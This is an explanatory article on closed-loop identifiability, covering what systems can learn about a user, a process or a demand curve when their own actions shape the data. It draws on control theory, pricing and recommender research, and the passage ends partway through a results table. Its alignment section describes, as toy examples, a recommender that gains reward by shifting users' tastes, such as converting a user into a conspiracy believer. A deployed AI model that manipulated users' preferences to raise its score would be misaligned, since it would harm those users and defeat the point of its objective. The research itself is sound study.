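# Estimating a user's preferences while changing them: the closed-loop identifiability problem

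## The problem: learning what a user wants while changing it

Many computer systems estimate what a person wants from how the person responds, and then act on the estimate. A music service picks songs based on past clicks, and a writing assistant shifts towards the style its user accepted last week. Such a system works in a closed loop, meaning that its actions depend on its earlier observations of the user. It observes responses only to the actions it took, and those actions may change the person it is learning about. The closed-loop identifiability problem is the question of how much anyone can still learn about the user under these conditions.

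A small invented example illustrates most of the problem. Two users of a music service each start with a 0.5 probability of clicking on a jazz track. The first user's probability rises towards 0.8 by a tenth of the remaining gap every round, whatever the service plays, perhaps because a friend has started taking this listener to concerts. The second user's probability rises by the same rule, but only in rounds where the service plays jazz. If the service plays jazz in every round, both probabilities go 0.5, 0.53, 0.557 and so on. The two users' click records then have exactly the same probability distribution, so no statistical method can tell from the records which user is which.

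To find out which kind of user it has, the service would need to withhold jazz for a while and then play it again. After twenty rounds without jazz, the first user would be at 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.76, and the second would still be at 0.5. A single click after the pause is weak evidence. With fifteen users who are all of the same kind, the gap between 0.76 and 0.5 is about two standard errors, which is decent evidence. If the pause lasts only one round, the values are 0.53 and 0.5, and equally strong evidence requires about 1,100 users.

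### The loop in symbols

In round t, the user has a hidden preference xₜ, the system takes an action uₜ, and the user gives a response yₜ. The log hₜ = (u₁, y₁, …, uₜ, yₜ) contains all actions and responses so far. The policy π is the rule the system uses to choose its next action based on the log, possibly with some randomness, so uₜ₊₁ = π(hₜ). The response yₜ depends on xₜ and uₜ, and the next preference xₜ₊₁ depends on xₜ and perhaps on uₜ.

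In the jazz example xₜ is the probability of a click when jazz is on, and uₜ is 1 in rounds with jazz and 0 in rounds without. The two users then obey:

- First user: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1 (0.8 − xₜ)
- Second user: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1 uₜ (0.8 − xₜ)

When uₜ is always 1, these are the same equation.

### Selection and influence

The system's action affects the user's side of the loop in two ways. It determines which responses are logged, which is called the selection effect. For example, a service that plays only jazz collects no data on how its users respond to folk. The action may also change the preference itself, which is called the influence effect. Either effect can occur without the other.

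Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, illustrate the problem of selection alone with two film viewers whose tastes never change. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender starts both on drama. Both rate it highly and get more of it, so the recommender ends up treating their tastes as identical, and each new rating reinforces the mistake. A recommender that kept choosing at random would eventually try science fiction and discover the difference, but it would also make many bad recommendations. Statistically, this is a missing-data problem. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, ask whether the distribution of the observed responses determines the distribution of the unobserved ones. It does not without an assumption that links the two.

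A broadcaster that plays the same randomly drawn items to everybody has only the problem of influence. Its record of responses is not lopsided, because past responses do not affect what it plays next and every kind of item gets played, but tastes can still change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes a model by Hązła and colleagues in which people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. When everyone in that model sees the same random content, the population almost surely ends up at two opposite poles. Dean and Morgenstern study personalised recommendations, where the two effects occur together. The system has to recommend something to observe a preference, and the recommendation changes the preference.

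The jazz service has both problems. It needs to find out whether it influences its listener, but its own selection keeps the informative rounds out of the log. Research on recommenders has often addressed only one of them. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) criticizes earlier work on biased ratings for leaving out users whose preferences change in response to recommended content, even though field experiments have shown that feeds can change opinions.

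### Identifiable, consistent, convergent

Someone who asks whether such a system "learns the user's preferences" may be asking any of three things, and the answers can differ.

A quantity is identifiable if no two different values of it would produce the same distribution of logs. According to Basse and Bojinov, the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term in 1949 to separate the noise of small samples from limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations". *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) quotes a definition from the causal inference literature that is more convenient for questions about actions the system did not take. Under this definition, a question is identifiable, given certain assumptions, if any two models that imply the same distribution of data also imply the same answer.

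The always-jazz log identifies how likely a click is if the service plays jazz again next round, because the answer is the same for both users. It does not identify how likely a click would have been after twenty rounds without jazz, because the answer is 0.76 for one user and 0.5 for the other. So it makes little sense to call a user's preferences identifiable without naming the question and the policy that produced the log.

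Such pairs also occur outside music. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and an observer who sees only the choices. They proved that a person who misperceives payoffs in a certain fixed way behaves exactly like someone who perceives payoffs accurately in a world with different payoffs. Any method for telling the two apart from choices alone is wrong at least half the time about at least one of them.

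An estimator is consistent if its estimates approach the true value as the data grow without limit. No consistent estimator exists for a quantity that is not identifiable. Any procedure run on the always-jazz logs gives the same distribution of estimates for both users, so it cannot converge to 0.76 for one and 0.5 for the other.

Even when a quantity is identifiable, the data may not reveal it. Suppose the service knows that taste climbs towards 0.8 by a tenth of the gap each round, and wants only the starting value x₀. Different starting values give different distributions of logs, so x₀ is identifiable. But x₀ mainly affects the early clicks, and its effect shrinks by a tenth every round. If x₀ is 0.5, a log of unlimited length carries only about as much information about it as five or six rounds with taste held at x₀ would. More rounds with this user therefore soon stop helping, though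 data from more users of the same kind would help. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) treats several cases of identifiable quantities that observed data cannot reveal. In the case named in the title, a sequence of bell-curve measurements gives no information about whether the measurements are independent or all equally correlated with one another. Maclaren and Nicholson add instability as a further obstacle. For some identifiable quantities, a tiny error in the estimated distribution of the data can produce a large error in the answer.

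Convergence means only that the estimate, or the policy built on it, settles down. Where it settles is another matter. In control engineering, the study of how to steer processes by feedback, van Schuppen (1994), in *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems*, argued for keeping the two apart, and proposed names that are still useful:

- The ideal system is the true process, run by the controller that suits it.
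- The real system is the true process, run by the controller that suits the estimate.
- The imaginary system is the estimated process, run by that same controller. It exists only in the engineer's mind.

Adjustment stops once the real and imaginary systems produce the same output. The real system then performs as well as the ideal one for some control goals but not for others.

Suppose the second jazz listener uses a service whose designers assumed that all tastes change by themselves. The service predicts click rates of 0.53, then 0.557, and both predictions are correct. Its estimate converges and its forecasts of the next click are as accurate as possible, but its prediction of the effect of twenty rounds without jazz is off by 26 percentage points. Engineers encountered this problem with industrial processes under automatic control. *Identification of processes in closed loop* (Gustavsson,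 Ljung and Söderström, 1977) surveyed what was already a rapidly growing literature on the subject. Controllers are commonly designed to act as if the current estimate were true, an approach called certainty equivalence. Campi and Kumar (1998) explain in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that, with this approach, an estimate can converge to a false value that matches the process only while the loop stays closed.

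A loop may also fail to settle. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) treats recommendations as control inputs that shift opinions across a social network. Once the objective that the recommender minimises loses a certain positivity property, minimising it no longer guarantees stable opinions, and a best recommendation may not exist. Settling is not always desirable, though, because a good estimate of a changing taste has to change with it.

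### Which preference?

So far "the user's preference" has meant xₜ, the taste of the moment. People who want a system to serve a user's preferences may have something else in mind: the taste before the system acted, or the taste the user would have had without it. After twenty rounds of nothing but jazz, the click probabilities are these:

| | Present taste | Taste before the system acted | Taste without the system |
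|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Second user | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The users differ only in the last column, and that is the column the log does not identify.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider each of these as a goal for an AI system and find problems with all of them. A system that aims at the user's present taste may have an incentive to change the user. Aiming at the original taste can prevent people from changing. For example, a therapy chatbot that learned its user's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would later have questioned. A system that aims at the taste the user would have had anyway can't try to help the user grow beyond it, which would be a strange restriction on a tutor. Better data would not settle the choice between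 these goals because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same mathematical example can make an influence look sinister or welcome, depending on the story told around it.

The third target also needs a definition of "without". Carroll and colleagues compare the system with a policy that always does nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define for a recommender. The earlier *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a recommender that picks at random. This is practical, but random recommendations also influence users. If a random service plays jazz in one round out of four, the second listener climbs to about 0.62 on average in twenty rounds. Measured against that baseline, nearly half of the always-jazz service's effect on this listener would be counted as natural change.

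### Why alignment researchers care, and which cases follow

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act on people's actual preferences, but most of its methods treat those preferences as fixed. A system that can change the preferences by which it is scored can score well without serving anyone. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns him into a believer, who values each further one at plus 100. Over three rounds or more, the best-scoring policy is therefore to convert him. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the service does not need to plan far ahead. It finds any item the user likes a little and keeps showing it until the user's taste has moved to match it. Ratings approach the maximum, though the service has learned very little about the person. These toy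 models show that systems can score well this way, but not how often deployed systems do so.

In each of the nine cases that follow, the actions depend on past responses, or did in the system under study, and researchers have established something definite about what can be learned from the data, whether the loop settles, or whether it settles on the truth. The cases were chosen for contrast, not sampled at random from products, so counting the failures among them can't show how common failure is. The first is a factory process, because it has no wishes to complicate the analysis and engineers worked out much of the mathematics on it. The next five are a taste that drifts while a system tracks it, recommenders whose users stay the same, recommenders whose users change, a model that a whole population reacts to, and a recommender trained to look far ahead. The last three are feeds with real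 readers, a cursor that adapts to users while they steer it with their muscles, and assistants that learn from their users' choices.

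## A factory process under a controller: where the problem was first solved

Paper machines, blast furnaces and chemical reactors run under automatic controllers. A controller measures an output, such as thickness or temperature, and keeps adjusting an input, such as a valve position or heater power, to hold the output near a target. An engineer who wants to design a better controller needs a model of the process without the controller. The obvious way to get one is to disconnect the old controller, vary the input freely and record the output.

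Engineers often can't run a process without its controller. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives cost as the usual reason. Production plants, heating systems and water works depend on their controllers and collect data around the clock while the controllers are on. Other processes can't run uncontrolled at all. Gustavsson and colleagues modelled a ball rolling freely along a motor-driven bar, and without control the ball very quickly rolls off the end.

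So engineers had to work from records made with the controller running. Some standard methods failed on these records and others worked, so people were unsure whether the task was possible. The setting is the same as with a user, except that the controller's actions don't change how the process works.

### One number where there should be two

Let y(t) be how far the output is from its target at time t, and u(t) the controller's adjustment. About the simplest process with any memory is

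y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t+1)

Here a is the share of a deviation that remains after one step if nobody intervenes, b is the strength of the input, and e is a fresh random disturbance at each step. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with a strength k known as its gain, so u(t) = −k·y(t). Substituting this into the first equation gives

y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + e(t+1)

The quantities a and b now appear only in the combination a − bk. A record of any length determines that one number, but it can't determine a and b separately. Here are two processes with the share of a deviation that survives each step, at three settings of the gain:

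| | a | b | k = 0.6 | k = 0.2 | Controller off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Process B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

At k = 0.6 the two processes produce logs with exactly the same distribution. If the engineer turns the gain down to 0.2, deviations in process A still fade, by a fifth per step, while those in process B accumulate. With the controller off, deviations in process B grow by 20 percent per step. The engineer can't tell from the record made at 0.6 whether turning the gain down is safe.

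Knowing k does not help the engineer. Gustavsson and colleagues showed that adding any number γ to b and k·γ to a leaves the fit unchanged. A and B are such a pair, with γ = 0.5. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, concludes that the estimates are not consistent because the best fit is not unique. Knowledge from outside the log can resolve the ambiguity. For example, if the engineer knows a from physics, then b follows.

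### Heating that seems to cool the room

An engineer who uses the wrong method can reach a wrong answer even when the log contains enough information. Suppose each unit of heating, u, warms a room by one degree and the weather adds v degrees, so the room's deviation from normal is y = u + v. A thermostat cuts the heating by two units for every degree above normal, and the occupants sometimes change the setting by r, so u = r − 2y. Each day gives one observation, taken after the heating and temperature have settled. Solving the two equations gives y = (r + v)/3 and u = (r − 2v)/3.

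If r and v are independent and have equal variance, fitting a line through the daily pairs of heating and temperature gives a slope of (1 − 2)/(1 + 4) = −0.2. Heating therefore appears to cool the room, although its true effect is +1. The estimate is wrong because the thermostat heats most on the coldest days, so the input is correlated with the disturbance. Similarly, if an assistant gives the most help to the users who struggle most, more help may be associated with worse results in its logs.

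If the occupants never touch the setting, the slope is −0.5, which is the inverse of the thermostat's rule. Gustavsson and colleagues describe this as a general hazard of methods based on correlations between input and output, which recover the inverse of the controller when there is no outside signal. If the occupants' changes have a hundred times the variance of the weather, the slope is 0.94, which is close to the true value.

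The prediction error method can avoid the bias without such large changes. It fits a model that forecasts each output from all earlier inputs and outputs, and chooses the parameters that minimize the forecast errors. The model includes a noise model, which describes how disturbances persist. If the noise model is right, the remaining error is the unpredictable part of the disturbance. The controller can't have reacted to it yet, so it is unrelated to the input. If the noise model is too simple, the remaining error also contains older disturbances that the controller has already reacted to, and the bias returns.

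Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, gives a formula for the size of this bias, frequency by frequency:

squared bias = (noise variance ÷ input power) × (share of input power due to fed-back noise) × (squared error of the noise model)

The product is small if any one factor is small enough. Enqvist demonstrates this on 10,000 samples from a simple process whose disturbances have a more complicated pattern than the process. A model with the right structure for the process but no proper noise model gives a biased estimate. Adding a suitable noise model makes the estimate accurate, even though the controller was running the whole time. The exercises from Linköping University include a more misleading example, also with 10,000 measurements, in which a standard frequency analysis shows a peak that the true process does not have. The uncertainty around the peak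 is low, so an engineer would have good reason to think it was real.

### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Engineers sort the methods for such records into three families, which differ mainly in what the engineer has to know. Process A, with an outside signal r added to the controller's adjustment (u = −0.6y + r), is enough to show how each family works.

In the direct method, the engineer ignores the feedback and fits y(t+1) to y(t) and u(t). The only data required are records of the input and output. The controller can be unknown and arbitrarily complicated, but the noise model must be accurate.

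The indirect method treats the whole loop as one system driven by r. In process A, the fit gives y(t+1) = 0.6·y(t) + 0.5·r(t), so b is 0.5, and the known gain then gives a = 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. The engineer must have measured r and know the controller. If the manual gives the gain as 0.8 when it is really 0.6, the estimate of a becomes 1.0. Real controllers cause similar errors when, for instance, a valve is already fully open and can't open further. The method's advantage is that it works even with a crude noise model.

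The joint method compares the effect of r on the input with its effect on the output. If someone holds r at 1 in process A, the output eventually rises by 1.25 and the input by 0.25, so each unit of sustained input raises the output by five units. The output's first response to r is 0.5, which is b, and combining this with the ratio of five gives a = 0.9. The engineer doesn't need to know k. The common versions do need a record of r, and Enqvist notes that both they and the indirect method are typically less accurate than the direct one.

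None of the three methods can make up for an uninformative log. Pelckmans states that they all need the same conditions for identifiability, and Gustavsson and colleagues add that if the most efficient direct method fails to identify the process, no other method based on the same input and output will succeed. Two decades later, Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) put the common methods into a single framework and compared how they behave as data accumulate. Forssell reports in his doctoral thesis, *Closed-loop Identification*, that most of them are the same prediction error method with the unknowns written in different ways. Ljung and Forssell's companion paper, *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (1999), worked out how to set up the noise model so that the direct method avoids the bias.

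The direct and indirect methods can differ when the controller is unstable or nonminimum phase. With such a controller, some versions of the indirect method are guaranteed to produce a model that would be unstable under the current controller, even though the real plant is stable under it (Codrons, Anderson and Gevers, 2002, *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller*). The direct method is not guaranteed to fail this way, but the engineer has to check the stability of the result afterwards.

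### Getting information into the record

The log at k = 0.6 lacks variation in the input that past outputs do not explain. Engineers call this variation excitation, and they have several ways to supply it.

The most dependable way to make the process identifiable is to add a test signal, a random adjustment on top of the controller's own. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that one independent test signal per input makes a linear process identifiable under any linear feedback, provided there is a delay somewhere in the loop. Random noise works as a test signal, but a single sine wave generally does not, because a fixed formula predicts each of its values from the two before it. An engineer who uses the direct method does not have to measure the signal.

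A test signal can be small if the engineer has time to wait. If its typical size is a tenth of that of the random disturbance in process A, it raises the variance of the output by only a quarter of a percent, but the engineer needs about 1,600 steps to estimate b precisely enough that 0.5 and 1.0 are two standard errors apart. Halving the size of the signal would quadruple the number of steps needed.

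Switching between controllers also works, without a test signal. Process A gives 0.6 at k = 0.6 and 0.8 at k = 0.2. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by the change in gain of 0.4 gives b = 0.5, and a = 0.9 follows. Pelckmans proves that the solution for this process is unique exactly when the two gains differ. For processes with as many inputs as outputs, two suitably chosen controllers are enough. After about 36 steps at the lower gain, process A's 0.8 is about two standard errors from process B's 1.0. This is much faster than using the small test signal, but if the process is B, its output drifts during those steps.

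A delay in the controller can help too. If it reacts to the previous output instead of the current one, so that u(t) = −k·y(t−1), the loop becomes

y(t+1) = a·y(t) − bk·y(t−1) + e(t+1)

Now a and bk multiply different quantities, so an engineer who knows k can recover both a and b. In *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975) derived exact conditions for identifiability in loops like this one, with a fixed linear controller and no outside signal.

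This remedy works only if the engineer knows beforehand how long the process's memory is. Suppose the process's output also depends on its own previous value, with some unknown strength c. The second coefficient is then c − bk, and the original ambiguity returns. Gustavsson and colleagues stress that the same log can't confirm the assumed memory length. An engineer may therefore get a unique answer with small standard errors, but its uniqueness depends on an assumption that the log can't test.

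A nonlinear controller can also resolve the ambiguity. If it responds weakly to small deviations and strongly to large ones, it is in effect switching between gains. According to Gustavsson and colleagues, feedback threatens identifiability only when a fixed, linear, noise-free rule ties the input to the output.

Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975) showed in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification* that closed-loop experiments can be more accurate than open-loop ones when output variance is capped. Plant managers usually care how much the output varies, and feedback removes variation caused by disturbances, which leaves more of the permitted variation for the test signal. For a simple process with one step of memory, the best design combines the controller that minimises output variance with random noise up to the cap. Switching between two controllers, each for half the time, does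 equally well. However, the engineer can't find the best controller without already knowing the process.

Gustavsson and colleagues also tried feedback on a fully loaded supertanker in the Indian Ocean. In one run of 78 minutes, rudder commands did not depend on the ship's heading. In another, of 59 minutes, an autopilot steered while the experimenters added disturbances to the rudder. The models estimated from the two runs were about equally accurate, but the heading varied only a quarter as much with the autopilot on, so the second kind of experiment could have continued for much longer. Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein (2018), in *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures*, note that, in general, an added signal improves the model but disrupts the control.

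### A controller that learns as it acts

So far, an engineer has collected a log and then estimated from it. A recommender or assistant estimates continually and usually acts on each new estimate as if it were true (certainty equivalence), so each estimate determines what data are collected for the next one.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, analysed this for processes that jump between states with probabilities that depend on the action and on an unknown parameter. The parameter comes from a finite list, and the designer has prepared a controller for each entry. At every step the system picks the most likely parameter given the log and applies the matching controller. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimate settles on a parameter that correctly predicts the loop's behaviour under its matching controller. The true parameter has this property, but false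 ones may have it too.

Processes A and B show how a system can get stuck on the wrong guess. Suppose the true process is A, and the designer has chosen a gain of 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, because B's input has a stronger effect. The system starts with the correct guess, A, so it applies a gain of 1.0. The output starts at 1, and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1. At this gain, the expected next output is 0.4 under A and 0.2 under B. The output has a 46 percent chance of falling below 0.3, which would make B look more likely.

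The system then switches to a gain of 0.6, at which the two processes behave identically. Every later observation is equally probable under A and B, so the odds never change again. One slightly unlucky step has fixed the estimate permanently, on very weak evidence. From then on the forecasts are correct and, in van Schuppen's terms, the real and the imaginary system agree, but the output varies 31 percent more than it would under the right controller.

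### Prices that confirm themselves

Sellers face the same problem when they learn demand from their own sales. Let the true demand be 100 − 10p units at price p. Revenue is p(100 − 10p), which peaks at 250 when the price is 5. Suppose the seller believes demand is 150 − 30p. The best price then appears to be 2.5, where the seller expects to sell 75 units. True demand at that price is also 75, so sales confirm the forecast every period, and the seller earns 187.5 instead of 250.

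Such a false curve exists for every other price in between. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, proved that a seller can get into trouble this way. They studied a seller who re-estimates a linear demand curve after each period and charges whatever price looks best, and showed that, with positive probability, the price never converges to the best one. The proof covers only cases where the price gets stuck at the highest permitted value, which may be very rare and which a manager would notice. Their simulations suggest that, worse, the price can also get stuck between the limits, and that its final value always differs from the best price.

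Whether a false estimate leads to the wrong action depends on the goal. Den Boer and Zwart compare pricing with the task of steering an output to a known target. A seller who only wanted to sell 75 units would be right to charge 2.5, whether they relied on the false curve or the true one. For that goal, any estimate that the data keep confirming leads to the right action. A seller who wants the most revenue has to know what would happen at prices nobody is charging, and sales at 2.5 don't show that. A recommender that tries to maximise clicks has the same problem as the seller who wants the most revenue.

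Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a seller who plans ahead optimally may settle forever on the worse of two prices, if future earnings count for less than present ones. The seller stops experimenting once another experiment would cost more than the seller expects to gain from it.

### How much experimentation is enough

The remedy is again excitation, but every test costs the seller revenue. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, measured the loss as regret, the expected revenue lost compared with a seller who knew the demand curve from the start. In the example, a seller stuck at 2.5 loses 62.5 per period, so regret grows in proportion to the number of periods, T. Keskin and Zeevi proved that no pricing rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. At that rate, quadrupling the number of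 periods only doubles the total regret.

This limit exists because, near the best price, the revenue lost in a test grows at the same rate as the information gained. In the example, charging 5 + d instead of 5 loses 10d² of revenue, and the information gained about the slope of the curve also grows with d². A smaller test loses less revenue but provides proportionally less information, so changing the test size doesn't avoid the limit.

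Keskin and Zeevi also found two conditions that together bring a seller close to the limit. First, prices must vary enough that the sum of their squared distances from their average grows at least as fast as √t, where t is the number of periods so far. Second, the sum of squared differences between each price charged and the price that looked best at the time must stay within a multiple of √t. Any rule that meets both conditions keeps regret within a multiple of √T·log T.

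One such rule has the seller charge the apparently best price unless it is too close to the average past price, in which case the seller moves it away. The minimum distance shrinks like t^(−1/4), so after 10,000 periods it is a tenth of what it was at the start. Den Boer and Zwart's earlier rule similarly forbids a shrinking "taboo interval" around the average past price. They proved that the estimates then converge to the truth and that regret grows only slightly faster than √T. The seller can instead charge two fixed test prices at intervals, with the number of tests growing like √t. Testing in a constant share of all periods makes regret proportional to T, as never testing can. Agrawal (1991) similarly added forced experiments to certainty equivalence for the kind of controlled processes Borkar and Varaiya studied, and used a bound on the probability of error to choose how often to run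 them.

Outside knowledge reduces regret. Keskin and Zeevi had lenders in mind, who often keep an interest rate fixed for a long time. Such a lender knows almost exactly how customers respond to that rate, but little about how they respond to others. The always-jazz service is in the same position. If the seller already knows one point on a linear demand curve, charging any other price, including the best one, reveals the slope. Earning and learning then no longer conflict, and regret can grow as slowly as log T. But the seller still has to experiment a little. In Keskin and Zeevi's simulation, always charging the price that seemed best made regret grow in proportion to T even with this knowledge, because prices could drift back to the old one, which reveals nothing new.

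These guarantees assume that the demand curve never moves and that test prices don't affect what customers want later. Under those assumptions, a seller can safely shrink its experiments because old results still describe current demand. If the curve drifts, a seller whose tests have shrunk to almost nothing may keep charging what used to be the best price.

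## Tracking a changing taste with a Kalman filter

Unlike the demand curve in the pricing example, tastes drift, so old ratings become less informative and a service has to keep updating its estimate. Suppose the service knows the rule by which a taste changes, including the effect of its own recommendations, but not the taste itself. Engineers handle this with a filter, which updates an estimate of a hidden, changing state after each new observation. Under these assumptions, feedback does not bias the estimate, but it affects which actions the service should take.

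A common model of recommendation describes items and users by lists of numbers. A film's list might contain 0.8 for horror and 0.1 for romance, and the user's list contains a liking for each. The predicted rating is the sum of the products. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, consider what happens when the user's list changes over time. With linear changes, the model is

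xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + wₜ

yₜ = uₜ·xₜ + vₜ

Here xₜ is the taste, uₜ the item and yₜ the rating. A determines how much of the taste persists, B how far items move it, and w and v are random disturbances. The rating is bilinear, meaning that it depends on the product of the action uₜ and the hidden state xₜ.

In an example with one feature, jazz, x is how much the user likes jazz (negative for dislike) and u is how much jazz is in the item. The taste follows xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + 0.1uₜ + wₜ, so each item pulls the taste a little towards itself, whether or not the user liked it. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, by contrast, people move towards what they already like.

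### One round of predicting and updating

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, keeps an estimate of the taste and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, the estimate and the rating noise each have a variance of 0.25, and w has a variance of 0.01. The service plays an item with u = 1.

1. The filter forecasts a rating of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
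2. The user gives 0.9, which is 0.4 above the forecast. The filter moves its estimate by a share of this surprise, called the gain. The gain is u × 0.25 / (u² × 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5, so the estimate rises to 0.7. The variance halves to 0.125.
3. The filter predicts the next taste as 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The new variance is 0.81 × 0.125 + 0.01, or about 0.11.

The term 0.1 × 1 in the last step is the service's influence. The filter adds it before the next rating arrives, so it doesn't treat a change that the service caused as new information about the user.

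The service now picks its next item using the estimate of 0.73. That estimate depends on the last rating, which depended on the taste, so the action is correlated with the taste. A correlation like this reversed the sign of the answer in the heating example, but it does no damage here because, as Sattar and colleagues point out, the action is a fixed number once the log is given. It can be recomputed from the log and the policy, so it adds no information about the taste. The rating is then a known number times the taste, plus noise, which is the kind of measurement Kalman's equations were made for.

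Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Given the log, the probability that the policy picks a certain item is the same for every possible taste, so it cancels. This holds for complicated or random policies, as long as their randomness doesn't depend on the taste. The filter's bell curve is then the exact distribution of the taste given the log, even though the ratings are products of random quantities and generally don't follow a bell curve. The mathematicians Robert Liptser and Albert Shiryaev studied such processes in the 1970s as "conditionally Gaussian". The result requires bell-curve noise, a bell-curve starting estimate, and correct values for A, B and the noise variances.

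### The action determines how much the service learns

In step 2, the variance fell from 0.25 to 0.125. With twice as much jazz in the item (u = 2), it would have fallen to 0.05, and with none (u = 0) it would have stayed at 0.25. Each rating increases the filter's precision (one over its variance) by u² divided by the noise variance. In an ordinary Kalman filter, the engineer can calculate all future variances before the first measurement arrives, but here they depend on what the service plays.

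This means that control engineers can't rely on the separation principle, which lets them design the filter and the controller independently. The principle holds for linear processes with linear measurements, normally distributed noise and a penalty that adds squared deviations and squared inputs. In that setting, a controller that treats the filter's estimate as the true state is optimal. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, showed that the principle fails when the action multiplies the state in the measurement. They kept the standard penalty, which favors holding the state near zero with small inputs. A recommender designed to get high ratings has a different goal, but its actions also determine what it learns.

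In an extreme example from the 2026 tutorial, the usual controller never observes anything. Suppose an app tries to keep a user's habit near a target and can use two inputs. A survey takes effort and reveals the habit without changing it. A nudge changes the habit but produces no response. The usual controller acts as if its estimate were the truth, in which case surveys would be wasted effort, so it never runs one. It follows a schedule of nudges fixed at the start. The habit doesn't return to the target by itself, so if random events add 0.1 to its variance each day, an initial variance of 1 grows to 11 after a hundred days.

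A service with only one kind of action can also get stuck. If it plays jazz in proportion to the user's estimated liking for it, and starts with an estimate of exactly zero, it plays no jazz, learns nothing and keeps the estimate at zero. Sattar and colleagues suggest starting with a random estimate as one way to avoid this.

### When the usual action is the worst one nearby

The 2025 paper also contains a case in which the usual controller's action locally maximises the cost, so that any small change to it would be an improvement. There is one state and one input, and two actions remain. The measurement has strength C₀ + C₁u. With x̂ for the estimate, the part of the expected cost that depends on the first action u is

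αu² + 2βx̂u + γ / ((C₀ + C₁u)² + κ)

The usual controller minimises the first two terms, which are the loss if the estimate is correct. The last term is the loss from being uncertain when choosing the second action. It is largest when C₀ + C₁u is zero, so that the measurement contains only noise.

In the paper's numerical example, α and C₁ are both 2.405, γ is about 0.03 and κ is 0.045. The usual action is −0.053. If C₀ makes this action cancel the measurement, the uncertainty term is 0.656. Moving the action by 0.196 in either direction adds 0.092 to the first two terms but reduces the uncertainty term to 0.111. The total expected cost falls by only about 9 percent, because most of it comes from the starting state and no action can avoid it. The two better actions are equally good, and neither is a linear function of the estimate.

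This reversal happens only if the measurement is precise enough, relative to the uncertainty about the state, that there is much to learn. The usual action is close to the best choice when it is far from the action that cancels the measurement. Repeated linear approximation, which engineers often use for nonlinear problems, doesn't help here because the model is already linear for any fixed action, so the procedure returns the usual controller after one step.

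A separate measurement that no action can weaken would keep the filter from losing track, provided it reveals the whole state. Sattar and colleagues require less: the part of the measurement that doesn't depend on the action must be enough to reveal the state and must be orthogonal, as a matrix, to the parts that do depend on it. This condition is too weak. Suppose a service's action u gives it a signal about jazz with strength 1 + u and one about folk with strength 1 − u. The condition is met, but a service that always chooses u = 1 gets no information about folk. If the taste for folk wanders without returning to any level, the error in estimating it grows without limit.

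### Actions that also serve as experiments

Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control in 1960 for control in which an action both steers a process and reveals something about it. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, distinguished between controllers that learn only passively, from whatever measurements their actions happen to produce, and controllers that can adapt actively because their actions also affect the uncertainty. Their paper became the standard reference for the claim that acting on the estimate alone is optimal exactly when actions don't affect the uncertainty. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, gave a counterexample to the claim and a relaxed characterisation. The failures above don't depend on the claim, since they follow from direct calculation.

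Exact dual control is usually too hard to compute. *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (Choi, Dean and Sattar, 2026) tested an approximation that plans with both the estimate and its variance. At each step, the controller searches for a good sequence of perhaps ten or fifteen actions. For each sequence it considers, it calculates how the estimate would move if every future measurement matched its forecast, and how much the variance would shrink. It then applies the first action of the sequence it chose, takes the measurement and plans again.

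They compared it with the usual controller on two simulated systems, one with randomly generated equations and one with three independent blocks that each have a position and a velocity. The average costs over ten runs of 300 steps were:

| System | Controller | State cost | Input cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Usual | 124.67 | 2.38 | 127.05 |
| Random | Plans with variance | 87.06 | 18.57 | 105.64 |
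| Three blocks | Usual | 876.22 | 53.93 | 930.15 |
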